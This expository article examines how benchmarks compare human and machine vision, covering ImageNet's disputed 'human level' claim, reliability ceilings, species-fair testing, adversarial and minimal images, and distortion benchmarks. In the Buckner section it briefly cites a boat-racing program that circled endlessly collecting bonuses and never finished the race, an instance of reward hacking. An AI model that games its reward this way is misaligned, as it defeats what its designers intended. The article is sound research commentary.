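# Benchmarks that compare human and machine cognition: lessons from vision and cognitive science

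## What a comparison between people and machines measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare different systems. Most benchmarks in artificial intelligence rank machines against other machines, but researchers in vision and cognitive science have built some that test both people and machines under controlled conditions. Some of these researchers want to know whether a machine has reached human ability at a task. Others want to know whether a machine is a good scientific model of how people see, predict or reason, and a high score does little to answer that question.

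### Basic terms

The best-known benchmark in computer vision is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have labelled by what they show. From 2010 to 2017, a yearly competition used 1,000 of its categories. Every group trained its program on the same 1.2 million or so photographs and tested it on the same held-out photographs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that this made rival designs directly comparable.

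A stimulus is the image, video or text that an experimenter shows, such as a photograph of a zebra. In a trial, the experimenter shows the stimulus once and the participant responds once, for example by pressing the key for "zebra". Psychophysics is the laboratory measurement of how responses change as the experimenter varies a stimulus under tight control. A psychophysicist might lower the zebra's contrast in ten steps and record the share of correct answers at each step.

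Many such experiments use forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of a few given answers even when unsure. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* describes an example by Rajalingham and colleagues. A distorted picture of an object appeared for 100 milliseconds, then two clear pictures appeared side by side, and the participant chose the one that matched. People, macaques and six computer models all did this task. Guessing gives a score of 50%, so all the participants have the same baseline.

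The machine in these comparisons is usually a deep neural network, or network. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe it as a very large collection of simple units with connections of varying strength, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data, such as photographs labelled "zebra", without anyone writing a rule for recognising zebras. Researchers then score the network on test data, photographs that were not used in training.

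Test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Items that differ from the training data in some systematic way are out-of-distribution (OOD). *A neural network walks into a lab* (Ma and Peters, 2020) gives the example of networks that learn to classify images at one level of visual noise and then fail at another. Such failures often come from a shortcut, a cue that lets a program answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. If every zebra in a collection of images stands on dry grass and no horse does, a program can tell the two apart perfectly by detecting dry grass.

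### Three questions behind one score

Reporting a single accuracy figure can conflate three questions: whether the machine does as well as people, whether it responds as people do on each item, and whether it reaches its answers by the same process.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
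| Program A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Program B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 80% |

Both programs are as accurate as the person, but only program A makes the same errors. Program B fails on two photographs that the person finds easy and succeeds on the two that the person gets wrong. Some overlap in errors would occur by chance. A program that failed on two of the ten photographs at random would fail on the same two as the person once in 45 tries, on average. Researchers therefore use a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the overlap expected from accuracy alone.

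Program A may use a different process from the person even though their answers match perfectly. Photographs 3 and 7 might be so dark that the person cannot make out the animal's ears. Program A might ignore ears and rely on the furniture in the background, which the dark also hides. A bright photograph of a dog on a sofa where a cat usually sits would distinguish the two processes, but none of the original ten photographs would.

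A network can reproduce the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which a still pattern seems to turn. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) argue that the network's mechanism must differ from the human one, because people need small eye movements or blinks to see the illusion and the network has neither.

The same paper reports an experiment in which a high score was misleading. Funke and colleagues drew images that each had one main outline, either closed or with a gap, among shorter stray lines. Psychologists think that people solve such a task by following the line and joining its parts into a whole. People chose the closed outline correctly on 88% of trials, and ResNet-50, a standard network, reached 99.95% after training on such images. The higher score did not show that the network had learned what a closed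 shape is, or that it had learned this better than people.

Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 altered versions of the images without further training. It still did well on curved outlines and outlines with more sides, but its accuracy fell to near chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the line. They also trained a second network that could use only 33-by-33-pixel patches of the 256-by-256-pixel images, and it still scored close to 90%. The task had a shortcut that its designers had not noticed. The stray lines were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end showed that the outline was open, and no one had to follow the line to find out.

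The experiment shows that a near-perfect score on this task did not require a human-like process. How ResNet-50 did the task is still unclear. When the stray lines were short, the patch network's cue no longer worked and it failed, but ResNet-50 still succeeded, so ResNet-50 was probably relying on something else. Failure on altered images can also have causes other than a missing ability, which psychologists discuss as the difference between performance and competence.

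For a long time, few people needed to separate how accurate a network was from how human-like it was. While networks did much worse than people, it was reasonable to treat the most accurate network as the most human-like, as *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* points out. That stopped working once networks caught up, which they were said to have done on ImageNet.

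### How "human level" was declared on ImageNet

The competition's main measure was top-5 error. A program names five categories for each photograph and is wrong only if none matches the official label. The winning program's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's network GoogLeNet won. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) then measured how well people did the same task. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not know what the 1,000 categories were, so the researchers relied on two annotators who had practised.

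The first annotator was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He writes that he is sometimes jokingly called the "reference human for ImageNet". He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing from an on-screen list that showed 13 example photographs for each category. He averaged about one image a minute, though a difficult dog or bird could take several minutes. His error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images.

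The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 5.8% of the same images wrong. GoogLeNet therefore made more errors than one annotator and fewer than the other in the same study. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list, which has more to do with knowing the list than with recognising what is in the image.

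Karpathy's 5.1% error rate became the figure for human performance on ImageNet. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the first published result below it, an error of 4.94% from six networks combined. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (Eckel, 2015), said the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" on the ImageNet task. The margin was 0.16 percentage points. The machine was tested on 100,000 images but Karpathy on only 1,500, which gives his figure an uncertainty of about 1.1 points either way. That range doesn't account for how well he represents people in general.

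Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on cases that people find trivial. The 2014 study had already found that Karpathy's errors differed from GoogLeNet's. Fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, accounted for 37% of Karpathy's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of Karpathy's.

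Later researchers found that the scoring had made the machines look better than they were. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, note that ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program allowed five guesses can name them all and be marked correct without being able to tell them apart. Three of the team marked every label that 72 networks had proposed for some 40,000 images as right or wrong, so a photograph of a desk with a laptop on it could have two right answers. About 18% of the images from the original set had more than one right answer.

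Five members of the team then trained for the task and labelled 2,000 of the images, half of them from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had collected using the same method. With one guess per image, all five did better than the machines of early 2015, by 3% to 9%. The best of them scored 97.3% on the original images and the best network of 2020 scored 95.5%, with overlapping margins of error. On the newer images, each person's accuracy stayed within a percentage point of their accuracy on the originals, while every network's fell, typically by 5% to 8%. By this measure, the 2015 announcement came about five years early, and even in 2020 networks matched people only on the images most like the training data.

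Networks have kept improving since, and the labels now limit how well the test can measure them. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022) found that the best models scored above 97% on a test that allows several right labels. Nearly half of the answers still marked wrong were in fact correct, although human reviewers considered 40% obvious errors. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 images of the validation set, the public part on which most groups report their scores. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that 3.8% of all the images contained no object from any of the 1,000 categories.

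In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Under the same relabelling, 61% of these images had a wrong label. Near the top of the scale, a better score on the original labels can therefore mean closer agreement with whoever made them.

### People's agreement with one another

Human judgement is not a perfectly consistent standard either. Guo compared two full relabellings of the validation set, both done by people, and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Tsipras and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that, for nearly 40% of images, annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one. A machine cannot fully agree with people who disagree among themselves, so its agreement with people means little unless we know how well people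 agree with each other.

The 2014 study gives a rough illustration. On 118 of the 1,500 images (8%), only one of Karpathy and GoogLeNet was right. The two human annotators differed in the same way on 25 of the 204 images that both had labelled (12%), so the first figure alone is weak evidence that GoogLeNet's vision is unlike a human's. The second annotator's lack of practice probably explains much of the human disagreement, and a fair comparison would need more people with equal training.

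Such a yardstick is a human reliability reference: a measure of how well people agree with other people on the same items. When responses are ratings, or the share of people who chose an answer, researchers usually estimate it by splitting their participants in half. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images look to people, follows the usual steps:

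1. Divide the participants at random into two halves.
2. Average the responses to each item within each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of averages across the items. A correlation of 1 means that the halves order and space the items identically, and 0 means no relation.
4. Repeat with many random splits and average the results, to get a half-to-half correlation *r*.
5. Correct for the fact that each half holds only half the people. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), estimates the reliability of the whole group's average.
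6. Take the square root. This is the highest correlation that a perfect model could expect to reach with the group's average, given the noise in it.

If the average responses of two halves of the group correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the full group is 1.20/1.60, or 0.75, and the ceiling for a model's correlation is about 0.87. A network that correlates at 0.70 with the full group's average response has reached roughly four fifths of that ceiling.

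Papers differ in which of these numbers they show as the human line, so readers have to check. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) and *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) use the uncorrected half-to-half correlation, which would be 0.60 in the example. The same network would then appear above the human line, though it is still well below the ceiling.

Comparing a model's scores with a human reference can reverse the impression that the raw scores give. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested how well language models predict survey results. One model's predictions correlated with the results from half the respondents at 0.65 for average answers and only 0.47 for differences by ideology. The two halves of the respondents correlated with each other at 0.98 for average answers and 0.35 for differences by ideology, so the model was far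 below the human reference on the averages and above it on ideology. A model can exceed this reference because its predictions don't have the sampling noise that comes from using half a sample of people.

Adding participants makes the human reference more reliable. *SCRIBE* (2026) analyses ratings of meaning for which a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when the raters saw no context, and 25 to 29 when they did. Reliable ratings can still be wrong, since people can agree closely about an illusion, and their reliability is established only for the kind of people who took part.

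### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use several methods to learn more than a single score can show. Some rerun published experiments under matched conditions to find out whether a gap between people and machines remains. In laboratory recognition tests, researchers blur, filter or add noise to pictures and record how quickly accuracy falls for people and for machines. They then compare errors picture by picture to see whether both fail on the same ones. To study how people and machines reach their answers, experimenters build stimuli in which one cue conflicts with another, so that rival explanations predict different responses.

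Other tests concern events. In prediction tests, a video stops early and the participant judges what will happen next. Surprise tests compare responses to possible and impossible events. Pooled collections of many psychology experiments test how well one language model can account for human choices across all of them. Audits of the human data in these comparisons examine how many people took part, who they were and what the researchers asked them to do.

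## Giving people and machines equal test conditions

A machine can fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested, or because something else about the test prevents it from showing that ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's performance, what it does on a test, from its competence, the knowledge or capacity it has. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected this distinction, and that some of the differences they reported might come from unequal test conditions.

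### Performance and competence

The distinction between what people know and how they perform comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker easily follows "The dog who bit the cat barked" but may get lost when a sentence contains two or three more such clauses. The speaker still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. By contrast, someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

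Psychologists who study infants and animals try to remove such obstacles before concluding that an ability is missing. Infants drop their toys as if unaware of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They may therefore drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because of their vocal tract. In the 1970s, researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up with human parents and children. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the rules for building one phrase inside another. This failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the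 competence for language, because the vocal tract could not explain it.

People and machines have different constraints. Human vision is sharp and colourful only near the centre of gaze, but a network usually receives an image that is equally sharp everywhere. A network trained on ImageNet must answer with one of 1,000 labels, while a person can say anything. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for such constraints. He offers three guidelines, each drawn from a published experiment: put human-like limits on machines, put machine-like limits on people, and, where equal limits are impossible or unhelpful, give each a version of the task that suits it.

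### Human-like limits on machines

An adversarial image is designed to make a network give a wrong answer. Usually, a program calculates how to change each pixel of a photograph slightly to move the network's output towards a chosen wrong label, applies the changes and repeats. In a well-known example, a change too small for a standard image file to store switched a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". People do not notice such changes, and many researchers took this as a sign that people and networks process images very differently. Firestone points out that an ordinary screen cannot display some of the changes, so they never reach the viewer's eye.

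In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) fitted ten networks with an extra first layer that blurs an image increasingly towards its edges, as the human retina does. They then altered photographs of cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbages so that the networks would classify one member of a pair as the other, such as a cat as a dog. The alterations were visible, at 32 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, but people with unlimited time could generally still tell what each photograph showed. Two networks not used to design the alterations gave the intended wrong answer 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of image.

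In the human experiment, 38 people classified the photographs by pressing one of two buttons. Each photograph appeared for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to cut short further processing. At this speed people made some errors even on unaltered photographs, so the experiment could detect a small influence on their choices.

An altered photograph might cause errors merely because it is a worse picture, so the experimenters used two controls. In one, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its strength and texture but removed almost all of its effect on the networks. People made more errors when the alteration was the right way up, clearly so for pets and vegetables but only marginally for spiders and snakes. In the other control, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong, such as "cat"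 and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They favoured the label that the photograph had been altered towards, whereas they would have chosen both equally often if the alteration had merely damaged the picture.

The effect was small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the upside-down control, for what appear to be the same 38 people. When the researchers removed the time limit for cats and dogs, people still got 13.5% of the altered photographs wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers concede that the alterations may have worked partly by covering up features people needed.

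Firestone presents the 2018 experiment as a case in which a limit on the eye shrank a difference that others had attributed to deeper processing. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the eye, because Elsayed and colleagues also aimed their alterations at ten networks at once, made them large enough to see, and showed the photographs very briefly, which itself limits people. Their only evidence about the blurring layer alone is one photograph of a cat, which looked less like a dog when they left the layer out.

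Further experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues show that neither the brief display nor the large alterations were essential. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which was more like a cat. The alterations changed pixel values by as little as 2 steps and at most 16. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people's answers matched the networks' answers a few percentage points more often than chance.

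Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not guide the choice. When people name what is in a photograph, their answers depend on the object, whereas the networks' answers depend largely on the alteration. People and networks are therefore both somewhat sensitive to these alterations but give them very different weight.

### Machine-like limits on people

Other adversarial images are patterns rather than photographs. They mean nothing to people, but a network labels them with great confidence. For example, AlexNet, an influential early ImageNet network, labels a set of bars and swirls a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the bars and swirls, but AlexNet can only output whichever of its 1,000 labels fits best.

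Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, placed a similar limit on people. They showed 200 people 48 such patterns and asked them to guess which of two labels the machine had chosen for each. One was the machine's actual label, and the other was picked at random from the labels of the other patterns. People were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of participants matched the machine more often than chance. In another version, participants chose from the same 48 labels to say what the image was, and 90% of them matched the machine more often than chance.

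The 88% and 90% are shares of participants, not answers. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data. Someone guessing among 48 labels would match the machine on an average of one pattern out of 48. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone who matched on two or more patterns as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who matched on exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. The real participants matched the machine on about 10% of the patterns, or five out of 48, and none of the 335 people in these two experiments matched it on half.

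Zhou and Firestone worried that people might be relying on crude resemblances, such as choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a yellow blob. They therefore had people choose between the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and people still preferred the first. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the machine's second choice may not be the hardest alternative for a person, since the machine puts more than 99% of its confidence in the first. They instead picked harder alternatives by eye. For a bright orange curve that AlexNet labels "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other answers.

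| What people chose between | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| The network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Four labels, with three random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% |
| Four labels, with three similar-looking alternatives | 28.5% | 25% |

The last two rows use the same ten patterns, and changing only the wrong answers removed most of the agreement. The network's 1,000 labels included all of those wrong answers, and its confidence stayed above 99%. In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new patterns that look like television static and asked people which of three matched a given label, with photographs of the real object for reference. People did no better than chance on any of them.

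The forced choice partly explains why the machine's answers are strange, because a network that cannot decline to answer has to pick a label. But giving people a short list of random labels makes their task much easier than the network's. To test people under a machine's limits, researchers need to include the difficult alternatives that the machine had to reject.

### Tasks suited to each

Psychologists who compare how different species respond to reward give each species a reward it values, such as water for rats and money for human adults. Firestone applies this reasoning to research on minimal images, the smallest pieces of a photograph in which an observer can still recognise the object.

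Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or lowered their resolution in small steps until fewer than half of the people they tested could name the object. Recognition fell suddenly. People might recognise an aeroplane from a piece showing its cockpit and wheel, for example, but hardly ever from a slightly smaller piece. The researchers called the size of this drop the "recognition gap". If 90% of people recognise the smallest usable piece and 20% recognise the next piece down, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for computer programs on the same pieces. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lacked.

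But human responses had determined where the cutting stopped, so these pieces were at the point where human recognition drops sharply. A program's recognition might drop just as sharply at a different point. To test this, Funke and colleagues repeated the search with BagNet-33, a network that can use only small patches of an image, in place of the people. At each step they kept the crop for which the network assigned the highest probability to the right answer, and they stopped when that probability was below 0.5 for every smaller crop. The network's average gap was 0.99.

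This shows that a network's recognition can also collapse suddenly, but not that it collapses more sharply than a person's. The human figure is the share of a group who recognised each piece, and the group's drop is less steep because people fail at slightly different points. The network's figure is the probability that a single network assigns to the right answer, which is often close to 0 or 1. For a picture of glasses, it fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

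The two studies also defined the gap differently. Each smallest usable piece has several slightly smaller versions. Ullman and colleagues subtracted the lowest score among these versions from the piece's own score, while Funke and colleagues subtracted the highest, which makes the gap smaller. The different definitions therefore cannot explain why the network's gap was so large.

The small amount of data is a bigger concern. The 0.99 is based on three photographs, because the network recognised only three of the nine photographs it was given well enough for the search to begin. Funke and colleagues also found a large gap with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, of which about 60% qualified. BagNet-33 was not among the programs tested in 2016, so the choice of crops was not the only difference between the two studies.

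The new result still removes most of the support for the claim that only people show a sudden collapse. People and machines still differ in which pieces they can recognise, but Firestone considers this less important than a difference in the kind of process, and compares it to a child preferring stickers to money. Funke and colleagues add that the 2016 argument would apply equally well to people. When another group chose the pieces by machine, people had the small gap, and nobody would conclude from this that people lack something critical for recognising objects.

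### The human standard

Fair conditions also require a realistic view of human ability. Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics often score machines against an inflated view, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". He takes the idea from animal research, where experimenters have compared children sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through Plexiglas.

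One complaint Buckner disputes is that networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on more than 160,000 human games and then on over 100 million games against versions of itself. Lee could not have played more than 50,000 games in his life. Buckner accepts such figures for machines but thinks the usual count for people is too low.

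Buckner's example is an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes, which might intuitively count as one example. Human vision takes in at least ten images per second, so ten minutes provides about 6,000 views, and the brain may replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner thinks a fair count would be tens of thousands of examples. That seems generous, since successive views of a toy are nearly identical and nobody knows how much the infant learns from each one. Counting the session as one example is also hard to defend. Adults who learn a new handwritten character from one example have already spent years reading and writing other characters.

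Buckner makes a similar point about programs that collect points without doing what their designers wanted. Critics say that this behaviour shows a lack of understanding, but nobody says that about people who do the same. A program trained on a boat-racing game steered in endless circles to pick up bonuses and never finished the race. In the game *Fallout 4*, some people earn experience points by building and dismantling statues for twelve hours straight.

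Buckner argues that if people also need many examples and exploit badly designed rewards, these failings do not distinguish machines from people. This would not show that the two work in the same way, and Buckner says he is not trying to prove that they do.

### A checklist and two more case studies

Funke and colleagues propose five points to check in any comparison of human and machine vision:

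1. **Isolate the property of interest.** People and networks differ in many ways at once, so a difference in scores rarely has one obvious cause.
2. **Align the test conditions.** Where this is impossible, as with a person's lifetime of seeing, researchers should state the difference and allow for it.
3. **Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms.** If a system solves a task in a certain way, that way is sufficient, but other systems may solve the task differently.
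4. **Test how far the result generalises.** A mechanism that matters for one set of images may not matter for another.
5. **Resist human bias.** Researchers easily assume that a machine does a task in the way that they would do it themselves.

The study of minimal images in "Five Points to Check When Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines" is mainly about matching the test conditions for people and machines. The paper's closed-outline experiment illustrates human bias, since people can easily assume that ResNet-50 follows the line as they do.

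The experiment shows how hard it is to satisfy the second point on the checklist. The 19 participants saw two images for a tenth of a second each and had to say which one contained the closed outline. ResNet-50 classified one image at a time and had no equivalent of a time limit. People would probably have scored higher with more time, so the gap between their 88.39% and the network's 99.95% is weak evidence of which is better at the task.

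When the researchers tested ResNet-50 on altered images, they chose the best cut-off between "open" and "closed" for each version. Without this adjustment, a network that can tell open from closed outlines might still score badly because its cut-off is in the wrong place for a new kind of image. ResNet-50 still failed on several versions.

People took only one of the 15 altered versions, in which the lines were white instead of black, and scored 90.52%. Funke and colleagues expected people to do well on the rest but did not test this. Before the white-line version, people had 48 practice trials with feedback on every answer, while the network had no training on white lines. People would very likely have managed without the practice, but we can't confirm that from this experiment.

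The remaining case study concerns the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 puzzles made from simple outlined shapes. In each puzzle, a hidden rule sorts images into two groups, and the solver has to learn the rule from examples. People usually need only a few. Some rules are spatial, such as whether one shape is inside another, and others depend on whether two shapes are the same.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained networks on these puzzles. The networks learned many of the spatial rules easily but stayed at or near chance on the same–different ones. People learned one same–different rule from six examples, and the best network had not learned it after a million examples.

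These networks were feed-forward, so signals passed through them once, from input to output. In the brain, later stages of processing also send signals back to earlier ones, which is called feedback. A version of the network with an attention mechanism did not have the same trouble. Kim and colleagues concluded that feedback processes such as attention and working memory are probably important for this kind of reasoning.

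Firestone saw this failure as the machine equivalent of Nim Chimpsky's. Human limitations could not explain the difference, because people did better than the machines. The labels could not explain it either, because people and machines had the same two. The images also did not seem to favour people, because ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks.

Funke and colleagues then tried ResNet-50, which is also feed-forward. It has 50 layers, whereas the earlier networks had at most six, and it had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. After training on 28,000 images per puzzle, it scored above 90% on all 23, including the same–different ones. Solving these puzzles therefore does not require feedback.

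Neither result shows whether people need feedback to solve the tasks. The small networks may have failed because of their size or their lack of earlier training. The attention version's success shows only that attention is one way to solve the tasks, and ResNet-50's success shows that there is another, which people may not use. Feedback and feed-forward designs are also hard to separate in principle, because any network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a longer feed-forward network, with each step becoming a further set of layers.

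Same–different rules were still harder for ResNet-50 to learn. Its accuracy on them fell further than its accuracy on spatial rules when it had only 1,000 training images, and also when it was not first trained on ImageNet. It is unclear whether people differ from the network in this way, because adults have spent years comparing objects before they see the puzzles, and nobody can test how an adult without that experience would learn.

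A score above 90% does not show that a model has a general grasp of sameness either. The same program generated the training and test images. ResNet-50 had also done even better on closed outlines before it failed on lines of another colour. Funke and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for other sets of puzzles.

### When a failure counts

One objection is that if researchers can blame any failure on the test conditions, no failure can ever show that a machine lacks an ability. They can always change another condition, such as the size of the network, the amount of training or, with a language model, the wording of the instructions.

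Firestone answers that fair conditions can confirm a difference as well as remove one, and he used the same–different puzzles as his example. ResNet-50's success on those puzzles badly weakens the example. He had considered what input the networks received, which answers they could give and whether the task suited them, but not how large they were or what they had learned beforehand. He knew of an early version of the work by Funke and colleagues and described its method as inefficient brute force. His narrower claim, that the networks of 2018 could not learn these rules efficiently, may well be true, but it is weak evidence about what feed-forward networks in general can do.

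Adjusting the conditions can also make people and machines appear similar when they are not, so researchers learn very little by adjusting a test until the two agree. Zhou and Firestone found strong agreement between people and AlexNet when the alternative labels were random, but most of that agreement disappeared when Dujmović and colleagues chose harder alternatives.

The objection is much weaker if anyone who blames a test condition for a failure has to predict what will happen when the condition changes, and then change it. If a chimpanzee is silent because of its vocal tract, it should do much better with signs. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar, so the vocal tract does not explain his failure to learn grammar. Researchers need to rule out only the excuses that someone has a reason to believe.

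Researchers also have to agree on what the ability is before they run the test. Buckner warns that people can define an ability in different ways, so a disagreement about values can look like a disagreement about facts. Critics can tighten the definition of "real" learning or "genuine" intelligence whenever a machine passes, and defenders can loosen it whenever one fails.

To show convincingly that networks lack the ability tested by the same–different puzzles, researchers would need to define that ability in advance, for example as judging whether two shapes match even when shapes of that kind never appeared in training. The networks would also need to pass a control task with the same images and form of answer, as the networks of 2018 did with the spatial puzzles, to show that they could take in the images and respond. The researchers would then vary the size of the networks, their earlier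 training and the number of examples, and would give people the same new shapes without extra practice.

If the networks still failed where people succeeded, the difference would be real for networks of that kind, trained in that way. The evidence would be stronger if adding one component, such as feedback, fixed the failure while adding an equal number of ordinary layers did not, because that would link the failure to a specific missing mechanism.

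Of the experiments described here, the one by Dujmović and colleagues using static-like patterns comes closest to confirming a difference between people and networks. People could not match any of the patterns to its label above chance, even with photographs to help them, while networks classified every one with confidence. The remaining alternative explanation is that human eyes may be too weak to pick up the details the networks use. Dujmović and colleagues point out that networks also fail when an object's colours change or it is turned to an unusual angle, and people can see those changes. They conclude that the networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

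## Recognising objects in distorted images

Experimenters can gradually blur a photograph or add noise to it to measure how much information an observer can lose before recognition fails. They plot the observer's accuracy against the strength of the distortion. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks in this way and found that people were much more accurate. In a larger version of the test three years later, the best networks were more accurate than people on most distortions.

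### The 2018 experiments

The team sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck, and distorted them in twelve ways. Some changes were mild, such as removing the colour. Others rotated the picture, lowered its contrast, blurred it, kept only its fine edges or scrambled its structure. Most distortions had seven or eight levels, from an intact picture to one that was almost unrecognisable. Each experiment had three to six observers, all students, who completed 82,880 trials in total across the experiments.

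People and networks did about equally well when only the colour changed. People were slightly more accurate than the networks at low contrast and much more accurate with noise, blur or rotation. As the images became more distorted, the networks increasingly chose from only a few categories. One network, ResNet-152, labelled almost all very noisy images as bottles.

These networks had learned from ordinary photographs, so the team next trained new ones on the distorted images. Each new network beat people on the distortion it was trained on, but this training rarely helped with other distortions. Uniform noise makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance, about 6%, on uniform noise, and one trained on uniform noise did equally badly on salt-and-pepper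 noise. Networks trained on eight distortions at once did little better, scoring 11% to 14% on the kind of noise left out of their training, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

A network can therefore learn to cope with one kind of noise without learning to ignore noise in general. People probably generalise much better, since the two kinds look alike to them and they had no special training in either. But the team tested people only on uniform noise, and judged only informally that the two kinds look alike.

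The study had two flaws that mattered later. Each observer saw a different random selection of photographs, so nobody could check whether people and networks failed on the same images. In half of the experiments, people also saw more of each picture than the networks, which received only a central crop with 77% of the area.

### How the 2021 benchmark works

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, fixed both flaws and enlarged the test. Their benchmark has 17 image sets. Twelve use the distortions from 2018, and the other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. All 17 are out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. Ninety observers completed 85,120 trials, and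 the team tested 52 models on the same images.

The observer sat in a dark room, a little over a metre from a screen, and saw a picture about 6 centimetres wide for 200 milliseconds. A pattern of random noise, called a mask, replaced it. The observer then clicked on one of 16 icons.

The short exposure and the mask make the comparison fairer to feed-forward networks, because they give the brain little time to use feedback. They also mean that the benchmark compares machines only with rapid human vision. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time, and describe the best models as exceeding "human feedforward performance".

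The benchmark uses 16 categories that everyone knows, so nobody has to learn a hundred breeds of dog as Karpathy did. The test therefore cannot show whether a network can tell a beagle from a basset hound. To convert an ImageNet network's 1,000 labels into 16 categories, the benchmark keeps the 227 labels that belong to one of the categories and averages the network's probabilities within each category.

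Averaging can give a different answer from adding. Suppose a network assigns 0.5% to each of 100 dog breeds and 15% to each of two kinds of clock. Adding gives 50% for dog and 30% for clock, so the answer is "dog", whereas averaging gives 0.5% and 15%, so the answer is "clock". If every label had the same number of training photographs, this network would have been trained on 50 times as many dogs as clocks and would be biased towards dogs by the same factor. Dogs and clocks are equally common in the test, and dividing by the number of labels corrects for that bias. The team could instead have retrained each network's last layer to give 16 answers, but retraining involves many small decisions that might have favoured some networks over others.

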